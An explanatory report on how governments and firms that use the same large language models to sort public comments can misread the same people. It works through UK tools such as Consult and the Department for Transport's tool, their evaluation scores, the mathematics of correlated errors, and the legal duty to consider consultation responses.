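# When organizations use the same AI models to interpret what people say

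## How shared models come to interpret what people say

Governments, employers and companies collect more written comments than their staff can read, and many now use large language models to sort and summarize them. A large language model (LLM) is a program that a developer trains on a vast body of text until it can read and write. LLMs are a type of foundation model, a large AI model that a developer trains once on broad data and that many firms then build into different products. (The European Union's AI Act uses the term "general-purpose AI model".) A handful of companies make the models that most large organizations use, so otherwise unrelated organizations can easily end up using the same model to interpret what people write to them.

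In an invented example, a woman who types slowly because of arthritis in her hands answers a government consultation on benefits, fills in her employer's staff survey and complains to an online shop, all in the same month. Each time, she says that the web form logged her out before she could finish, and that such time limits shut out people with bad hands. All three organizations use software that runs on the same model, and each time it files her comment under "technical problems". Their charts show slightly more website faults, and disability appears on none of them. Each organization has misfiled only one comment out of thousands, which is a low error rate. Only the woman is in a position to notice that the same error happened three times, but she doesn't see the charts.

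Several products that interpret what people say use models from the American company OpenAI. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) has built a tool for reading consultation responses, and the official record, DSIT's *Consult* (2025), lists its model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft states that the comment summaries in Viva Glint, its staff-survey product, use an OpenAI model that it calls GPT-4.0. The customer-service software firm Zendesk names OpenAI as the vendor it uses to summarize customers' complaints and sort them by intent. Fonseca (2024), the firm's head of AI, announced in May 2024 that GPT-4o was going out to all of its AI customers, after a test and roll-out that took no more than 24 hours. Details like these date quickly because suppliers often change models. Consult is still on trial, and *Processing consultation responses to support policymaking*,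 a page by the Incubator for AI, the government team that builds the tool, gives 2027 as the date for the wider roll-out.

Cost explains most of the sharing. Few organizations can afford to build their own automated systems, as *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) points out, and a model that somebody else has already trained is cheap to adapt. The venture capital firm a16z surveyed 100 executives at very large companies and found that 78% of the companies had OpenAI's models in production use and 44% had those of its rival Anthropic, so at least a fifth used both. (The Decoder, reporting the survey, noted that a16z is an investor in OpenAI.) The survey covers every kind of use, so it doesn't show how many of these companies use a model to go through comments. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, describes strong concentration in the computing power, data and skills behind the models,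 but falling prices for the models themselves and continuing competition for the lead. The model that most organizations share may therefore change from year to year, but their reliance on a few models seems more stable.

### From a comment to a bar on a chart

A deployment is one organization's use of an AI system for one purpose. Deployments that read comments usually follow the same steps, whatever the product. First, the organization collects the text. The model then classifies the stance of each comment, meaning whether it supports, opposes or is neutral towards a proposal. Products for staff and customers more often classify sentiment, meaning whether the writer sounds pleased or displeased. The next step is theme generation. A theme is a recurring point in a set of comments, which an analyst or a model names and describes. For a consultation on advertising unhealthy food, DSIT gives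 "freedom of choice" and "making healthy food cheaper" as examples. The model lists the themes in each batch of comments and merges the lists into one shorter list, which staff may then edit. In the next step, theme mapping, the model marks which of the listed themes each comment mentions. Finally, the software counts the marks and draws the chart.

A mistake at one step carries over to the next. Consult sorts comments by stance before it looks for themes, so if the model misjudges a comment's stance, the comment goes into the wrong batch. Merging is riskier for unusual points. Twenty people in twenty different batches may each mention time limits, but the merged list may include only "technical problems". Once the list is final, even accurate mapping cannot recover the lost theme. The UK government's evaluation of a second tool, for transport consultations, describes the same two stages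 of theme generation and theme mapping. Each stage of that tool uses an ensemble, which combines several model readings of the same text into one answer, for example by majority vote.

Theme generation also seems to be the task most affected by the choice of model. In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,260 public comments on an American food-benefit rule. The models were nearly interchangeable at identifying stance, matching human labels between 92.7% and 95.6% of the time on average. But when the models were asked to name each comment's main argument freely, one produced 137 distinct themes on average and another 237. An agency that tested only for stance would conclude that any of the four was suitable.

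Evaluators score theme mapping by comparing it with a human reader's work. Suppose a reviewer finds three themes in the woman's answer to the ministry: the form is too long, payments arrive late, and time limits shut out disabled people. The software marks only the first two. Precision is the share of the software's themes that the reviewer also found, here 2 out of 2, or 1. Recall is the share of the reviewer's themes that the software found, here 2 out of 3, or about 0.67. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.8. Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) does the same calculation with lettered themes, then averages the scores over all responses.

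"True" in these definitions means only that the reviewer marked the comment, and another reviewer might not have. More importantly for this question, F1 is an average over comments within one deployment, so two organizations can each score 0.8 whether they fail the same people or entirely different people.

### How much do two organizations share?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) uses the term "algorithmic monoculture" for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm. The metaphor comes from farming, where a single crop can fail everywhere at once. The opposite is polyculture, in which decision-makers rely on different algorithms. Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between, so it helps to ask exactly what two organizations share.

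Organizations may share a model because they bought the same product. They then also share the supplier's instructions to the model, the way it merges themes, and the date of every update. This pattern is established in hiring. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) cites one supplier of screening software with 700 client companies, including over 30% of the hundred largest American firms.

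Organizations may also have bought different products that use the same model. Perceptyx (2025), a competitor of Viva Glint in staff surveys, lists OpenAI as the subcontractor for its own comment-reading feature. An employer that switches from one supplier to the other changes the instructions, the dashboard and the contract, but may keep a model from the same developer. How much the surrounding product matters is an open question. Bommasani and colleagues expected that building several systems on one foundation model would make them fail the same people, but found that it did so only sometimes, depending on how the model was adapted. Training a thin final layer on top of an unchanged model made failures coincide more than retraining the whole model did. Sharing training data reliably made systems fail the same people. Their language experiments used RoBERTa, a small model by later standards,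 and adapted it in ways quite unlike giving written instructions to an LLM. The result is therefore a reason to doubt that sharing a model always leads to shared failures, but it is not much of a guide to the size of the effect.

The loosest kind of sharing does not require a common supplier. Different developers train on overlapping text with similar methods, so their models may have correlated errors, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same cases more often than chance would produce. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated that nine models from seven families provided about as much information as two independent votes on a test of textual reasoning. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families in labelling shop products. However, some comments are so garbled that any reader would misinterpret them,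 so shared errors on them don't necessarily mean that the models have the same weaknesses. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree too much always depends on how one defines independence and on which models and items one compares.

These degrees of sharing also differ in how easy they are to detect. The product appears on the invoice, and the model sometimes appears on a list of subcontractors. People can detect correlated errors only by giving the same texts to several models and comparing the mistakes.

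### Three effects that are easy to confuse

Critics of shared models have at least three different worries, and evidence for one need not be evidence for another.

One worry is that every organization misreads the same people, as happens to the woman with arthritis. The equivalent in hiring is systemic rejection, in which every organization that assesses a person gives them the unfavourable result. Because this worry concerns individuals, measuring it requires following the same person from one organization to the next.

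Shared models can also distort totals. If the ministry's software undercounts complaints about accessibility and the shop's overcounts them, anyone who looks at both gets a fair idea of how common such complaints are. If both undercount, the errors no longer cancel out, and the second chart seems to confirm the first. This can happen without anyone being worse off than their neighbour. It's also possible for the totals to be right while some people's complaints are always misfiled. For example, a model might file every slow typist's complaint under "technical problems" and, by a different mistake, file an equal number of complaints about broken links under "accessibility". The totals would be correct, but every organization using the model would still leave the woman's complaint out of its accessibility count.

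The remaining effect can occur even when the model makes no errors. Any summary leaves most things out, and many different summaries of the same comments are defensible. Beth Simone Noveck argues in *Democracy's Compression Problem* (Reboot Democracy, 2026) that every act of compression determines what becomes visible and what an institution learns. If a hundred institutions summarize comments with the same model, they may all notice the same topics, and each could defend its list. The four models in the food-benefit experiment organized the same set of comments differently, which suggests that using a mixture of models would at least spread attention more widely. F1 is of little help here because there is no correct list of themes to score against.

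### What a hundred agreeing reports are worth

A standard formula expresses the worry about totals. Suppose that k organizations each estimate the same quantity from the comments they receive, such as the share of people who have trouble with online forms. Each estimate has an error with variance (average squared distance from the expected value) s². Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two organizations, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

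To get the variance of the mean of the k estimates, add up all the variances and covariances and divide by k². There are k variances, each equal to s², and k(k − 1) covariances, each equal to r × s². The result is

variance of the mean = s²[r + (1 − r)/k].

Only the second term shrinks as more organizations join. The first, r × s², is a floor. Now, n independent estimates would have a mean with variance s²/n, so one can ask which n gives the same variance as the k correlated ones. The answer is

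equivalent number of independent estimates = k/(1 + (k − 1)r).

Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives both formulas for panels of judges who partly share their biases. The figures below assume 100 organizations whose individual estimates are typically off by 10 percentage points (the standard deviation, or square root of the variance).

| Correlation between errors (r) | Equivalent independent estimates | Typical error of the mean |
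|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1.0 point |
| 0.1 | about 9.2 | 3.3 points |
| 0.5 | about 2.0 | 7.1 points |
| 1 | 1 | 10 points |

The row for 0.1 is surprising because a correlation that most people would dismiss as weak removes nine tenths of the evidence. Adding organizations does not help much, because the equivalent number can never exceed 1/r, which is ten when r is 0.1 and two when r is 0.5.

The formula assumes that all the organizations are equally noisy and that every pair is equally correlated. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) gives a related caution for judges scored right or wrong: the equivalent number translates directly into the variance of their average error only if their errors vary equally. A larger problem is that the formula omits any bias all the organizations share, because variance measures scatter and a shared bias produces none. If all hundred understate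 the figure by five points, so does their mean, whatever the value of r. Arbuzov's example of a committee trained alike shows how this misleads people. Twelve members whose biases correlate at 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent members would, while their random noise drops to 0.29 of one member's, so their joint verdict is much steadier than any single verdict but hardly less biased.

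A minister who sees the same finding in a consultation, staff surveys and complaints statistics will feel that three sources agree, and so will a journalist or a court. The equivalent number roughly measures how far that feeling is justified, even though nobody formally averages a ministry's chart with a shop's.

### Who bears the errors

The worry about individuals needs a different calculation. Take five organizations, each of which misreads 10% of the people who write to it, and assume that everybody writes to all five. If the errors are independent, the chance that all five misread a given person is 0.1 multiplied by itself five times, or 1 in 100,000. If the five use one model and their errors are identical, it is 1 in 10. The average number of misreadings per person is 5 × 0.1 = 0.5 either way. For a population of one million the whole distribution looks like this:

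| Organizations that misread the person | People, if errors are independent | People, if errors are identical |
|---|---|---|
| None | 590,490 | 900,000 |
| One | 328,050 | 0 |
| Two | 72,900 | 0 |
| Three | 8,100 | 0 |
| Four | 450 | 0 |
| All five | 10 | 100,000 |

Each column contains 500,000 misreadings. If the error rate stays the same, sharing a model changes how misreadings are distributed among people but not how many there are. When errors are independent, about 41% of people are misread at least once, and almost nobody is misread every time. When errors are identical, 90% of people are never misread, and the other 10% are misread by every organization.

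Bommasani and colleagues turned this comparison into a measure. They divide the observed rate at which people fail everywhere by the rate expected from the separate failure rates if failures were independent. A value of 1 means that failures coincide no more often than they would by chance, and here the value is 10,000. Even partial sharing raises the value substantially. If three of the five organizations use one model and the other two have independent systems, the chance that all five misread a person is 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times what it would be if all five systems were independent.

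Whether the right-hand column is worse depends on how the harm from misreadings adds up. If every misreading does a person the same harm, the columns are equally bad. The case against sharing assumes that a first misreading does little harm, because another institution may still pick up the point, and that the fifth out of five does much more, because no other institution is left. That seems plausible for the woman with arthritis, who wants somebody to change a form, but less so for a minor complaint about delivery times.

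Chance also affects who ends up in the unlucky tenth. For many tasks, several models are equally accurate overall but give conflicting results for the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) calls this the Rashomon effect. A purchasing department that chooses between these models on price is also, with no way of knowing it, choosing which people will be misunderstood.

The error rate may also change, since organizations usually adopt a shared model because they think it is better. Suppose it misreads 5% of people where the five separate systems each misread 10%. The average falls from 0.5 misreadings per person to 0.25, but the number of people whom all five organizations misread still rises from 10 in a million to 50,000. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved a stronger result for hiring, that a shared algorithm can be more accurate than each firm's own method and still lower the average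 quality of the people hired, because the second firm to choose has no new information and repeats the first firm's mistakes. Their result depends on firms competing for the same candidates. Organizations do not compete for comments in that way, so the result only suggests that the best choice for each organization may not be the best for all of them.

### A new harm, or a better reader?

One of two broad views is that sharing a model adds a harm that no single deployment shows. Each of the five organizations can audit its own software thoroughly, find that it misreads 10% of people, and reasonably accept that error rate. The 100,000 people misread by all five can be identified only by combining the organizations' records, and ordinarily nobody has the access or the duty to do that. Rules that grade each use by its own risk, as the EU AI Act largely does, can miss this harm for the same reason.

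The other view compares the software with what it replaces. Before Consult, according to DSIT, British civil servants had no standard process for analysing responses, and when two policy advisers labelled the same responses with themes, they agreed 62% of the time. How a comment was labelled therefore depended a good deal on who read it. A model that applies one standard to everybody could well be an improvement even if the standard is flawed. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, offer the most thorough defence along these lines, with hiring as their main example. They point out that human decision-makers also make correlated errors, through shared culture and prejudice; managers in general tend to underrate applicants with a foreign accent. They add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct in one algorithm than in the interplay of many. They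 also note that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people go without one under monoculture as under polyculture, though probably different people.

Not all of their arguments about job applications apply to comments. The one about a fixed number of jobs does not, since no quota limits how many comments an institution can understand correctly. The argument from market forces also looks weaker, because a firm that spots good candidates its rivals overlook gets better staff, while a ministry that spots a grievance its neighbours have missed mostly gets more work. The point about human errors does apply, and the disagreement depends mainly on it. Ten tired analysts with the same training and the same assumptions about who fills in web forms may also have filed the woman's comment under "technical problems", in which case the software has left her no worse off. To show that sharing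 a model does new damage, one has to show that the models' mistakes coincide more than those of the people they replaced, by enough to outweigh any gain in accuracy.

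## Consult: one tool for reading UK government consultations

British government consultations come close to allowing that comparison, because officials who used to do all the reading have tested the software against their own work. Reading responses by hand was expensive. Incubator for AI counts around 500 public consultations a year, at a total cost of about £20 million, with outside consultants charging up to £100,000 for a single consultation and taking months to finish. These figures are uncertain. The team's own evaluations give 600 consultations a year, and an older description in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Consult (GOV.UK)* gives 700 to 800 and a cost of £80 million. In the older description, 25 analysts take three months to read 30,000 responses and write the report, or roughly 20 responses per analyst per working day.

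Usually an analyst reads some of the responses, drafts a list of themes and trains a team to apply it. The team then reads every response and tallies the themes. Each department or contractor does this in its own way. When DSIT had two policy advisers label 1,200 responses between them, they made procedural errors in 29, such as skipping a response or putting a label in the wrong place. A team at one ministry and a contractor at another probably wouldn't make such errors on the same people's responses, though they may well share assumptions about what matters.

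### From a response to a theme

DSIT's official record divides Consult's work into six tasks, each with its own written instructions to an LLM. Four of them are classifying answers as agreeing or disagreeing, finding themes in batches of answers sorted by that label, merging the lists of themes (which DSIT calls condensation), and matching the themes to answers, with a reason for each choice. The other two reword the question and the themes. Suppose a ministry asks whether it should license clinics that offer lip fillers. Consult first expands the question with background from the consultation document so that the question makes sense on its own. After condensation, a refinement step rewords the themes so that they no longer take sides. For example, "licensing will ruin small clinics" might become "effect on small clinics".

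Errors in the agree/disagree step can affect which themes the tool finds. In DSIT's early test, the model matched a senior adviser's judgement about 85% of the time, much as the human labellers did. Suppose 1,000 people answer the question about clinics, 800 in favour and 200 against, and the model gets 15% of each group wrong. The "against" pile then contains 170 opponents and 120 supporters, so about four in ten of its answers are misplaced. The other 30 opponents are mixed in with 680 supporters. One of them may have written, sarcastically, that licensing is a great idea for anyone who wants small clinics to close. In a batch full of supporters, that objection is less likely to become a theme and survive condensation.

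Mapping can partly correct for the wrong label. If enough correctly labelled opponents mentioned small clinics, the theme is on the list and the model can still match the sarcastic answer to it. But the refined themes no longer show whether the people who raised them agreed or disagreed, so anyone who wants to know which side is worried about small clinics has to rely on the agree/disagree labels, some of which are wrong.

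Officials now check the list before mapping starts. In the first live trial, four Scottish officials went through several rounds of merging, splitting and renaming themes. They told Incubator for AI that each round was as hard as the one before, partly because they could not edit the themes after signing them off and so felt the list had to be perfect. For the next trials, the team gave officials a longer list to choose from.

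The public documents don't make clear which model Consult uses today. DSIT's record, which names GPT-4o, has not changed since May 2025. Its "model version" entry gives only the version of the interface to Microsoft's Azure cloud service, not the release of GPT-4o. Consult's AI steps are in a separate open-source package, and the project page, Incubator for AI's *ThemeFinder*, lists compatible models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others. The page also advises against using the package for critical purposes yet. Its sample code still calls GPT-4o, but that is weak evidence of what Consult uses. Since the team can swap models, a single change could alter how every department's responses are read, and the published test scores would no longer describe the tool in use.

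### How well Consult matches human readers

The government has published results from four tests. They cover a past consultation, a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures, a review of the water industry, and a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits. "Identical" in the table means two readers chose exactly the same set of themes for a response.

| Test | What the human readers did | Consult against people | People against each other |
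|---|---|---|---|
| Past consultation | Two advisers labelled 600 responses each; a supervisor supplied the correct answers | 62% identical (with the supervisor) | 62% identical (adviser with adviser); 70–73% (advisers with the supervisor) |
| Cosmetic procedures | One reviewer per response corrected Consult's themes | F1 0.76; 60% identical | Not measured |
| Water industry | Two groups of experts reviewed a sample | F1 0.79 and 0.82 | F1 0.74 |
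| Disability benefits, main responses | Reviewers corrected Consult's themes | F1 0.816; 73% identical | F1 0.710; 65% identical |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, first round | Two reviewers per response corrected Consult's themes | F1 about 0.46 and 0.42 | F1 about 0.48 |
| Disability benefits, campaign responses, second round | One reviewer per response corrected Consult's themes | F1 about 0.86 | Not measured |

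In the early test, Consult chose the same set of themes as the supervisor 62% of the time, and the two advisers agreed with each other at the same rate. Comparing these figures can mislead, because both advisers agreed with the supervisor more often than Consult did. DSIT judged Consult comparable to one of the two advisers, and pointed out that counting only identical sets gives no credit for partial matches. DSIT tested theme generation separately, using synthetic responses that were tidier than real ones and whose themes the team knew in advance.

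The Scottish consultation had six open questions and more than 2,000 responses. Incubator for AI concluded that Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes almost identically, and argued that policymakers need the ranking more than the exact counts. On most questions, themes differed in rank by less than one place on average, but on four of the six, one theme differed by four or five places. On the only question for which the evaluation gives all the counts, the top two themes were reversed. Consult counted 318 mentions of theme A and 277 of theme B, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329. An official who saw only Consult's chart would have thought A was the main concern.

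The corrections were also concentrated in particular themes. On the same question, theme A accounted for 84 of the 148 removals and theme B for 70 of the 216 additions. The evaluators welcomed this because it should help them find and reword a troublesome theme early. It also means that Consult's errors differ from those of a tired reader, whose random mistakes largely cancel out in a big consultation.

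Consult was worse at handling points outside the list of themes. Reviewers and Consult could label a response "Other" if it gave a reason that no theme covered, or "No reason given" if it gave none. Reviewers used "Other" 793 times, and Consult used it 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's "No reason given", so the software had recorded some people as giving no reason when they had given one. The software wasn't at fault every time, because some reviewers used "Other" for negative comments or overlooked an existing theme. Reviewers also later decided that Consult's original long list had included most of the missing themes, which were lost when people and software shortened and edited the list.

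The water review's results come from a government press release, *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. In its main comparison, Consult agreed with at least one of two groups of experts almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This favours Consult, which could match either group, while each group could match only the other. A third group of people who agreed with each of the others 55% of the time could match at least one of them in up to 77.5% of cases, so the counting method could account for most of the gap. The F1 scores are a fairer comparison and still favour Consult, though the press release leaves out whether the experts saw its answers first. The press release also reports that Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the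 results, which is less than two seconds per response, so they can only have checked a sample.

### What seeing the tool's answer first does to the score

In the Scottish and disability-benefits tests, reviewers saw each response with Consult's themes already ticked. They could change the themes, but it was quicker to leave them as they were. The median review took 23 seconds in the Scottish test and 19 in the disability-benefits test. Any error a reviewer doesn't correct counts as agreement and raises the score.

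Modest leniency among reviewers would be enough to change the results. Suppose that reviewers working alone would choose the same themes as Consult for 62% of responses, the rate at which the supervisor agreed with it in the early test, and that reviewers who see its answers first accept 29% of the suggestions they would not have chosen themselves. The measured rate of identical answers would then be 62% + (0.29 × 38%), or 73%, the figure for disability benefits, even if the tool had not improved. This is only an illustration, because there is no estimate of how lenient the reviewers were in the evaluation, and the consultations differed.

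When reviewers start from Consult's answer, it can also appear to agree with them more than they agree with each other, which makes the software look better than the people checking it. Suppose Consult ticks themes A and B, one reviewer adds C and another adds D. Each reviewer has an F1 of 0.8 with Consult, but the reviewers share only two of their three themes, so their F1 with each other is about 0.67. The disability-benefits scores, 0.816 and 0.710, follow the same pattern.

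Those two scores also come from different rounds. Two reviewers checked each of 17,000 responses in the first round, which produced the 0.710. Policy experts then gave more feedback on the themes, and a single reviewer checked each of another 70,738 responses, which produced the 0.816. On the campaign responses, Consult did slightly worse in the first round than the reviewers did against each other, so a shared starting point doesn't always make it look better. Its score on them nearly doubled in the second round, which Incubator for AI found encouraging. Better-worded themes may explain the jump, but they would probably have helped reviewers agree with one another too, and this can't be checked because the second round had only one reviewer per response.

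A cleaner test would have some reviewers finish their labels before they see Consult's. The early test seems to have come closest to that. In it, Consult did as well as experienced advisers on agreement and somewhat worse on themes, which is a respectable result given that it took three minutes to do work that took people six hours.

Incubator for AI tested whether Consult works less well for people with a health condition or disability, like the woman with arthritis. It compared respondents to the disability-benefits consultation who reported one with those who did not. Consult's F1 was 0.819 for the first group and 0.815 for the second, and reviewers found a point missing from the theme list in about 4.4% of responses from each. This is good evidence against a broad bias if the reviewers corrected Consult's answers freely. The comparison doesn't show much about narrower groups, such as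 people who find typing painful.

### One method for every department

Few consultations depend on Consult so far. In July 2026 DSIT opened a waiting list because demand exceeded capacity. If the full rollout goes ahead in 2027 as planned, one set of instructions could replace the methods that hundreds of teams and contractors now use to interpret responses.

Using one tool has advantages. Consult looks for themes in all the responses, whereas a human team often drafts its list from a sample, and it avoids the errors people make when they lose their place in a spreadsheet. Developers can also correct a fault once for every department. Scottish officials quoted in *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the 2025 announcement of the first live trial, said that Consult removes bias and makes the analysis more consistent. But a tool can be consistent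 and still biased if it applies the same mistaken idea to every response. Departments would share a method, but their counts would be hard to compare because each question gets its own list of themes.

*AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) describes an experiment by Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle on how much the method of analysis matters. They analysed 63 United Nations documents on AI in four ways. Five experts read the documents closely and caught implicit relationships and assumptions that the software missed. A statistical topic model, which looks for words that tend to occur together, produced 14 rough topics without quotations to support them. An analyst using a custom version of GPT-4 and a written protocol produced 713 labelled passages, which the researchers grouped into 12 themes. The fourth method used a script to send each document to a GPT model, which returned 473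 labelled passages under 57 overlapping themes. Two more passes reduced the themes to nine.

The script is the closest of the four to Consult. To get from 57 themes to nine, the researchers had to decide when two themes were similar enough to merge, and no technical test could settle that. In the article's words, "Whoever writes those criteria decides which themes exist". This is why Turobov and Coyle call the choice of method a governance decision. They want a department's accountable officer to sign off on the method, with its trade-offs stated, and someone would have to answer for the result even if the models were better. They also recommend that analysts develop the themes themselves after a model has done the first round of labelling.

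The experiment is a limited guide to consultations because it used only a few documents, all of them formal. All four methods also found the same core subjects, including human rights, ethics and security, which suggests that the biggest themes will usually appear whichever method is used. Smaller themes are less likely to. The Incubator for AI writes the instructions Consult uses to merge themes, and departments start from the resulting list. They can edit it, but the Scottish officials who did so later thought they should have trusted the software more and changed less. If other departments edit less as a result, the Incubator will in effect make more of the decisions about which themes to merge.

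Alternatively, different bodies could use different tools, as some already do. The Department for Transport has its own. LOTI's *Consultation thematic analysis using large language models* describes a tool for London's councils that can run on a range of models, including ones on a council's own computers. Using different tools preserves some variety, but it means that several tools have to be tested and maintained.

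Nobody seems to have the job of examining Consult's effect across departments. DSIT's data protection team classes the Incubator as a data processor, which handles personal data on behalf of others. Each department is responsible for its own data and completes its own data protection impact assessment, which would not ordinarily reveal that two departments had misread responses from the same kind of person. The Incubator is in the best position to look for recurring errors because it has reviewers' corrections from several consultations. However, its published evaluations have so far examined each consultation separately, and it would be assessing its own product.

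Respondents can do little to fill the gap. DSIT provides no separate appeals process for Consult because, it says, the tool makes no decisions. It leaves complaints about a consultation to the department concerned. Reboot Democracy argues that people should be able to contest a system's summary of their views. To do that, they would need to see which themes the software had assigned to their responses.

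Outsiders also struggle to find out where else the government uses the same model. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) draws on documents obtained by the campaigning organization Open Rights Group, which says that the Home Office's two asylum tools are also built on GPT-4o. One of them summarizes asylum interviews, and 45 of the 203 summaries that the Home Office checked failed. Summarizing an interview is a different task from sorting consultation responses, so these failures don't show how often Consult fails. Neither asylum tool appears on the government's public register of algorithms, so a researcher who relied on the register would not learn that the two departments use the same model.

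### The duty to consider responses

The courts set a standard for how public bodies treat consultation responses. In *R v Brent London Borough Council, ex parte Gunning* (1985), a case about school closures, the High Court accepted four requirements for a fair consultation, which the Supreme Court endorsed in *Moseley v Haringey* (2014). The body must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage, give enough reasons for people to respond intelligently, allow them adequate time, and conscientiously take their responses into account before it decides. A body that has no legal duty to consult but chooses to must still do it properly.

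Ministers have never had to read every response to give a consultation conscientious consideration. They rely on summaries by officials, and the Court of Appeal accepted this practice in a 2005 case about a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. But the court refused to assume that a minister knows everything officials know. If a summary omits something so important that the minister was bound to consider it, the decision is open to challenge. On that reasoning, a department could not defend itself by showing that a decisive objection had been in Consult's database.

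It is less clear how much of the reading people must do themselves. DSIT acknowledges that all responses need to be properly read and considered, and has been working on the question with lawyers. *Half a million words analysed by AI* describes a cautious approach, in which a government team had ChatGPT summarize about 50 of the largest responses to a consultation while staff still read every response. The plans for Consult go further. According to the 2025 announcement, officials would soon stop reviewing every response individually in major consultations. They would check the themes and the sorting on a dashboard, where they could still search for and open particular responses.

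The water review has already divided the reading in this way. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, 48,345 of them through organized campaigns. It used Consult to help find themes in the open answers to its questionnaire, while policy experts individually analysed the long submissions that water companies, regulators and environmental groups sent in other formats. This was practical, because Consult is designed for answers to set questions rather than long technical submissions. But it meant that organizations with the staff to write a long submission could count on a human reader, unlike members of the public who filled in the questionnaire.

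A court would normally examine the use of Consult one consultation at a time, asking whether the department had considered the responses to its proposal, but a ruling might affect other departments too. If a judge found that Consult had lost an objection the minister needed to see, every other department that had used the same version would have to check its own consultation for the same flaw.

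## The Department for Transport's tool: does asking one model family several times help?

A court ruling about Consult would have little bearing on transport consultations, because the Department for Transport (DfT) has built its own software with the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI. The department runs about 55 consultations a year, and some attract hundreds of thousands of responses. Its Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) sends the same responses to a model several times and combines the answers, much as a researcher might ask several colleagues to label the same comment. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) says that version 1.0 used Google's Gemini family of models. The value of the extra readings as second opinions therefore depends on how often closely related models make the same mistakes.

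### Several readings, one list

CAT gives the model background on the consultation, then the responses in batches, and asks it for themes. It does this several times, and the department calls each pass an "analyst". CAT shuffles the responses before each pass because LLMs can overlook material in the middle of a long text. A comment about time limits in the middle of a batch in one pass may come first in the next. Further model calls merge the overlapping lists of themes into one, and officials can trace each final theme back to the passes that produced it.

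People then read a random sample of responses and check the list against it. They can remove, reword, merge, split or add themes. Users said this took an average of 160 minutes per 100 responses. Mapping starts only when they have finished. CAT uses several separate model calls to check whether a response mentions a theme, and records the theme only if a majority of the calls identify it.

In early tests, the department also tried a more varied design that combined LLMs with clustering, a statistical technique that groups passages by similarity. The best combination found 81% of the themes on human lists. The department still preferred to use LLMs throughout, because recall was more consistent and the tool would improve as the models did. Those are sensible engineering reasons, but the choice removed a step that did not depend on an LLM's judgement.

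### How much a vote can correct

Suppose three readers each decide whether a comment mentions a theme, and each is wrong on 20% of comments. The majority vote is wrong whenever at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096, and all three with probability 0.2³ = 0.008. The vote is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single reader. If the three always make the same mistakes, the vote is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single reader.

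Related models probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose that 10% of comments mislead all three readers, perhaps through sarcasm, and that the readers err independently on the rest. Each reader's overall error rate stays at 20% if it misreads one in nine of the remaining comments, since 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The majority is wrong on the remaining comments with probability 3 × (1/9)² × (8/9) + (1/9)³, or about 0.034. The majority's overall error rate is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.034, or about 13.1%.

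| How the readers err | Error of a three-reader vote | Error of a five-reader vote | Share of wrong three-reader verdicts that are unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 10.4% | 5.8% | 8% |
| Together on 10% of comments, otherwise independently | 13.1% | 11.0% | 77% |
| Identically | 20% | 20% | 100% |

In the mixed case, adding readers soon stops helping, because no number of them can bring the error below 10%. The Department for Transport suggests that disagreement between model calls could show people which responses need expert attention. Checking every split vote would catch 92% of the wrong verdicts if errors were independent, but only 23% in the mixed case. The remaining wrong verdicts would be unanimous, so the comments behind them would seem to be the easiest to interpret.

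The model's confidence does not help identify wrong answers either. The department expected the probabilities behind the model's yes-or-no answers to be lower when the answers were wrong, but they were close to certainty for every label the department tested, including those that human reviewers rejected.

Voting improved mapping, especially the ranking of themes, but the evaluation doesn't report the size of the gain or how often the calls disagreed, so it is hard to tell which row of the table best describes CAT. One clue comes from a test against labels that people had made independently. CAT found 90% of the themes they had marked, but only 71% of its own marks matched theirs. Reviewers elsewhere complained that it could "read too much between the lines". Voting should remove most errors that only one call makes, so the extra marks that remain suggest a tendency the calls share. But some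 of the extra marks may be due to the human labels. On most questions, a mark counted as correct only if at least two of three paid annotators had made it, so a theme marked by CAT and only one annotator counted against CAT.

### Blind scores and live scores

In that blind test, the people and CAT analysed the same responses without seeing each other's work. The department also scored CAT in live pilots, where people started from its output and corrected it.

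| | Blind test | Live pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Theme generation: material | 11 questions, 165 human themes | 32 questions, 480 themes after review |
| Theme generation: recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Theme generation: precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Theme mapping: material | 11 questions, about 9,100 responses | 7 questions, 720 responses |
| Theme mapping: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In the blind test, CAT found 124 of the 165 human themes, and its recall ranged from 0.57 to 0.85 across questions. Half of CAT's themes matched nothing on the human lists. People may have missed those points or thought them too minor, or the model may have invented them, and the evaluation didn't separate these explanations. The matching is approximate because another LLM decided which themes were the same. Its decisions had an F1 of 0.8 when the department compared them with human ones.

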